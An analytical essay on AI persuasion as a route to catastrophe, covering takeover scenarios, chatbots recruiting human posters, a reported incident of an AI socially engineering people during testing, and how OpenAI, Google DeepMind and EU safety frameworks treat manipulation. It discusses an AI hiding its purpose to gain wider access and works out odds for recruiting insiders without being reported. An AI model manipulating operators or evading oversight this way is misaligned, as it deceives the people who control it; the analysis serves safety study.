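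Linch currently rates AI's persuasive ability between that of professionals and the best humans in laboratory settings, but only between that of average people and professionals in the real world. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), an earlier article by Linch, explains that persuasion in the broader sense is hard to measure because it includes building relationships and shaping what a whole group believes, as well as winning an argument. One sign of the gap between laboratory and real-world ability is that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI no faster than other office work, whereas software engineers have adopted it very quickly.

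The sceptics' usual reply, that AI systems can't get people to listen, is weaker for catastrophes than for elections. Tadepalli's essay is subtitled "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". A political campaign has to get voters to listen, but engineers who use an AI system at work already read what it writes all day.

Jake Steckler raises a different objection in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), arguing that seizing military power is much harder than many takeover stories suggest. An AI system that had won the support of a dozen employees would still face governments and armies. Steckler thinks safety advocates should concentrate on more immediate dangers, such as poorly controlled AI in military systems. One story he examines, from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, hardly involves persuasion. In it, AI agents gain control of an AI company's operations, and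 governments and armies come to depend on the company's systems because they are useful.

Since writing most of the article, Linch has seen new evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can do all of that research itself. An AI system that no longer needs researchers has less reason to persuade them. Barnes wrote in 2021 that once AI can plan strategically better than people, manipulation is just one of its tools.

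An AI system may also win cooperation without trickery. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interests. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the person and itself. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* likewise argues that people will have good reasons to trust the system, which won't act like a pushy salesman. The danger is that they won't notice when something is wrong. An engineer might give an agent wider access for the good reason that it will then finish its work sooner. On the hidden-influence account, the agent has still manipulated the engineer if it also sought the access for a purpose it hid.

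A sceptic might doubt that an AI could talk a minister into anything a clever human adviser could not. Leaders have always had persuasive advisers, and they protect themselves by listening to several who disagree. That protection weakens if all the advisers consult the same AI assistant, or if the questions become too complicated for the minister to judge who is right.

There is at least one small real case. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) mentions a July 2026 incident during cybersecurity testing in which an Anthropic system socially engineered people, meaning it manipulated them to achieve a goal. The incident is evidence that an AI agent may try to use people to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that an agent could keep a person's help for months.

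### When the intermediary becomes the target

Opinion leaders matter in the two-step flow because other people listen to them, but a general or a system administrator can matter because of what they are able to do. If an AI system persuades the general, it doesn't have to persuade the soldiers, who may follow an order they dislike. The administrator may have no followers. AI manipulation would still need a human in these cases, but it would need that person's authority or access, not their ability to convince others.

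If a catastrophe would need only a few helpers rather than a mass audience, different evidence is relevant. A mass campaign can succeed even if 99 people in 100 ignore it, but a conspirator may be caught after one failed approach. Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of winning over any employee it approaches, and each employee has a 10% chance of reporting it. If it approaches 50 employees, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one helper (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), but a 99.5% chance of being reported (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). It would do better to approach one carefully chosen person whom it is very likely to persuade.

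Experiments on the public measure average shifts in opinion, which are weak evidence of that kind of reliability. The AI in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues persuaded 48% of the participants who had opposed its position. But they were answering a survey about policy, and they couldn't lose a job or go to prison for changing their answer.

Well-placed people are harder to fool in some ways, since they have training, colleagues and rules that require a second signature. But they are easy to reach without advertising if they already use the system. Ulf Kristersson, for example, consulted chatbots for a second opinion while he was prime minister of Sweden.

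### People who post for their chatbots

Some people already spread messages for chatbots they are attached to. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes users who formed intense relationships with chatbot characters and then posted on the characters' behalf. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up, explains that these "spiral personas" spread from one user or model to another through "seeds" and "spores". CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports a separate search of hundreds or thousands of Reddit accounts that also found people posting for AIs.

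If these accounts are right, the chatbots have recruited human intermediaries without any operator paying or deceiving those people. In the discussion of the essay, Lopez suggests that many users act not only from kindness towards the AI but also from hope about a new era and an inflated sense of their own importance in it, which the chatbot has encouraged. A newspaper in 1940 could hardly have rewarded people with such a feeling of belonging and importance.

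The evidence is weak, however. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a blogger's response, praises Lopez for working through a year of public posts but disputes two main claims. People who post publicly about a chatbot are not typical of its users, and there is no comparison group to show whether the chatbot caused the behaviour. Lopez found that mental illness, an interest in mysticism and heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics were common among those affected, so some of them might have joined another unusual movement instead, and others may have been role-playing.

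A very rare effect could also produce large numbers of accounts. If one in 100,000 of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in mid-2025 had behaved this way, that would have been 7,000 people. A collection of their posts can't show whether anyone outside the group believed the message. Most of these users probably have no audience, unlike the Kremlin's hired commentators, who had one before anyone recruited them.

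### What the official thresholds measure

AI developers publish safety frameworks that define when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. The frameworks differ on whether they cover manipulation.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined four levels of persuasion risk, based only on how persuasive a model's content was. A model at the medium level was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A high-level model matched a "country-wide change agent", and a critical one could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI planned to release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. A model that out-persuades champion debaters has clearly passed the medium benchmark in text conversations. It is harder to say whether it matches a country-wide change agent, whose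 influence comes partly from already having millions of listeners.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in the second *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the criteria but did not specify which ones it failed. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

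The criteria are reasonable grounds for excluding election manipulation, but poor grounds for excluding coups. A swung election rarely kills thousands of people, and a slow decline in public reasoning is hard to measure and isn't immediate, but a coup could be both deadly and irreversible. OpenAI still studies, but does not yet track, part of the danger from persuading a few people. One of its research categories is an AI's ability to carry out a long attack alone, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed".

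Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a research category. Constantin reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework again because of a model's hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI has also revised the Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the old one.

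Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's removal. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably add to harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and specifies no audience size. It considers the scale of a model's release only when judging whether the safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind (2026) says its tests measure whether manipulation works and how often a model attempts it.

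Google also treats manipulation only as misuse by people. An AI system that manipulated its own operators would fall under a separate level, whose definition covers models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight but doesn't mention persuasion.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that the makers of the most capable models must assess. Its description of that risk includes attempts to influence either large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The code also lists a model's number of users among the factors that can increase risk.

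| Document | What counts as dangerous persuasion | Does reach count? | Does persuading a few powerful people count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Content as persuasive as a given kind of human persuader | No | Yes, including to extract secrets or control states |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No level for persuasion | No | Only as part of an autonomous attack, in a research category |
| Google, April 2026 | Power to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm | Only when judging safeguards | Yes, if people misuse the model |
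| EU code, July 2025 | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour | Yes, as a source of risk | Yes, explicitly |

The EU code sets no common limit and leaves each company to define when the risk becomes unacceptable. Google and OpenAI have both signed it, so OpenAI has agreed to assess a risk in Europe that its own framework leaves out.
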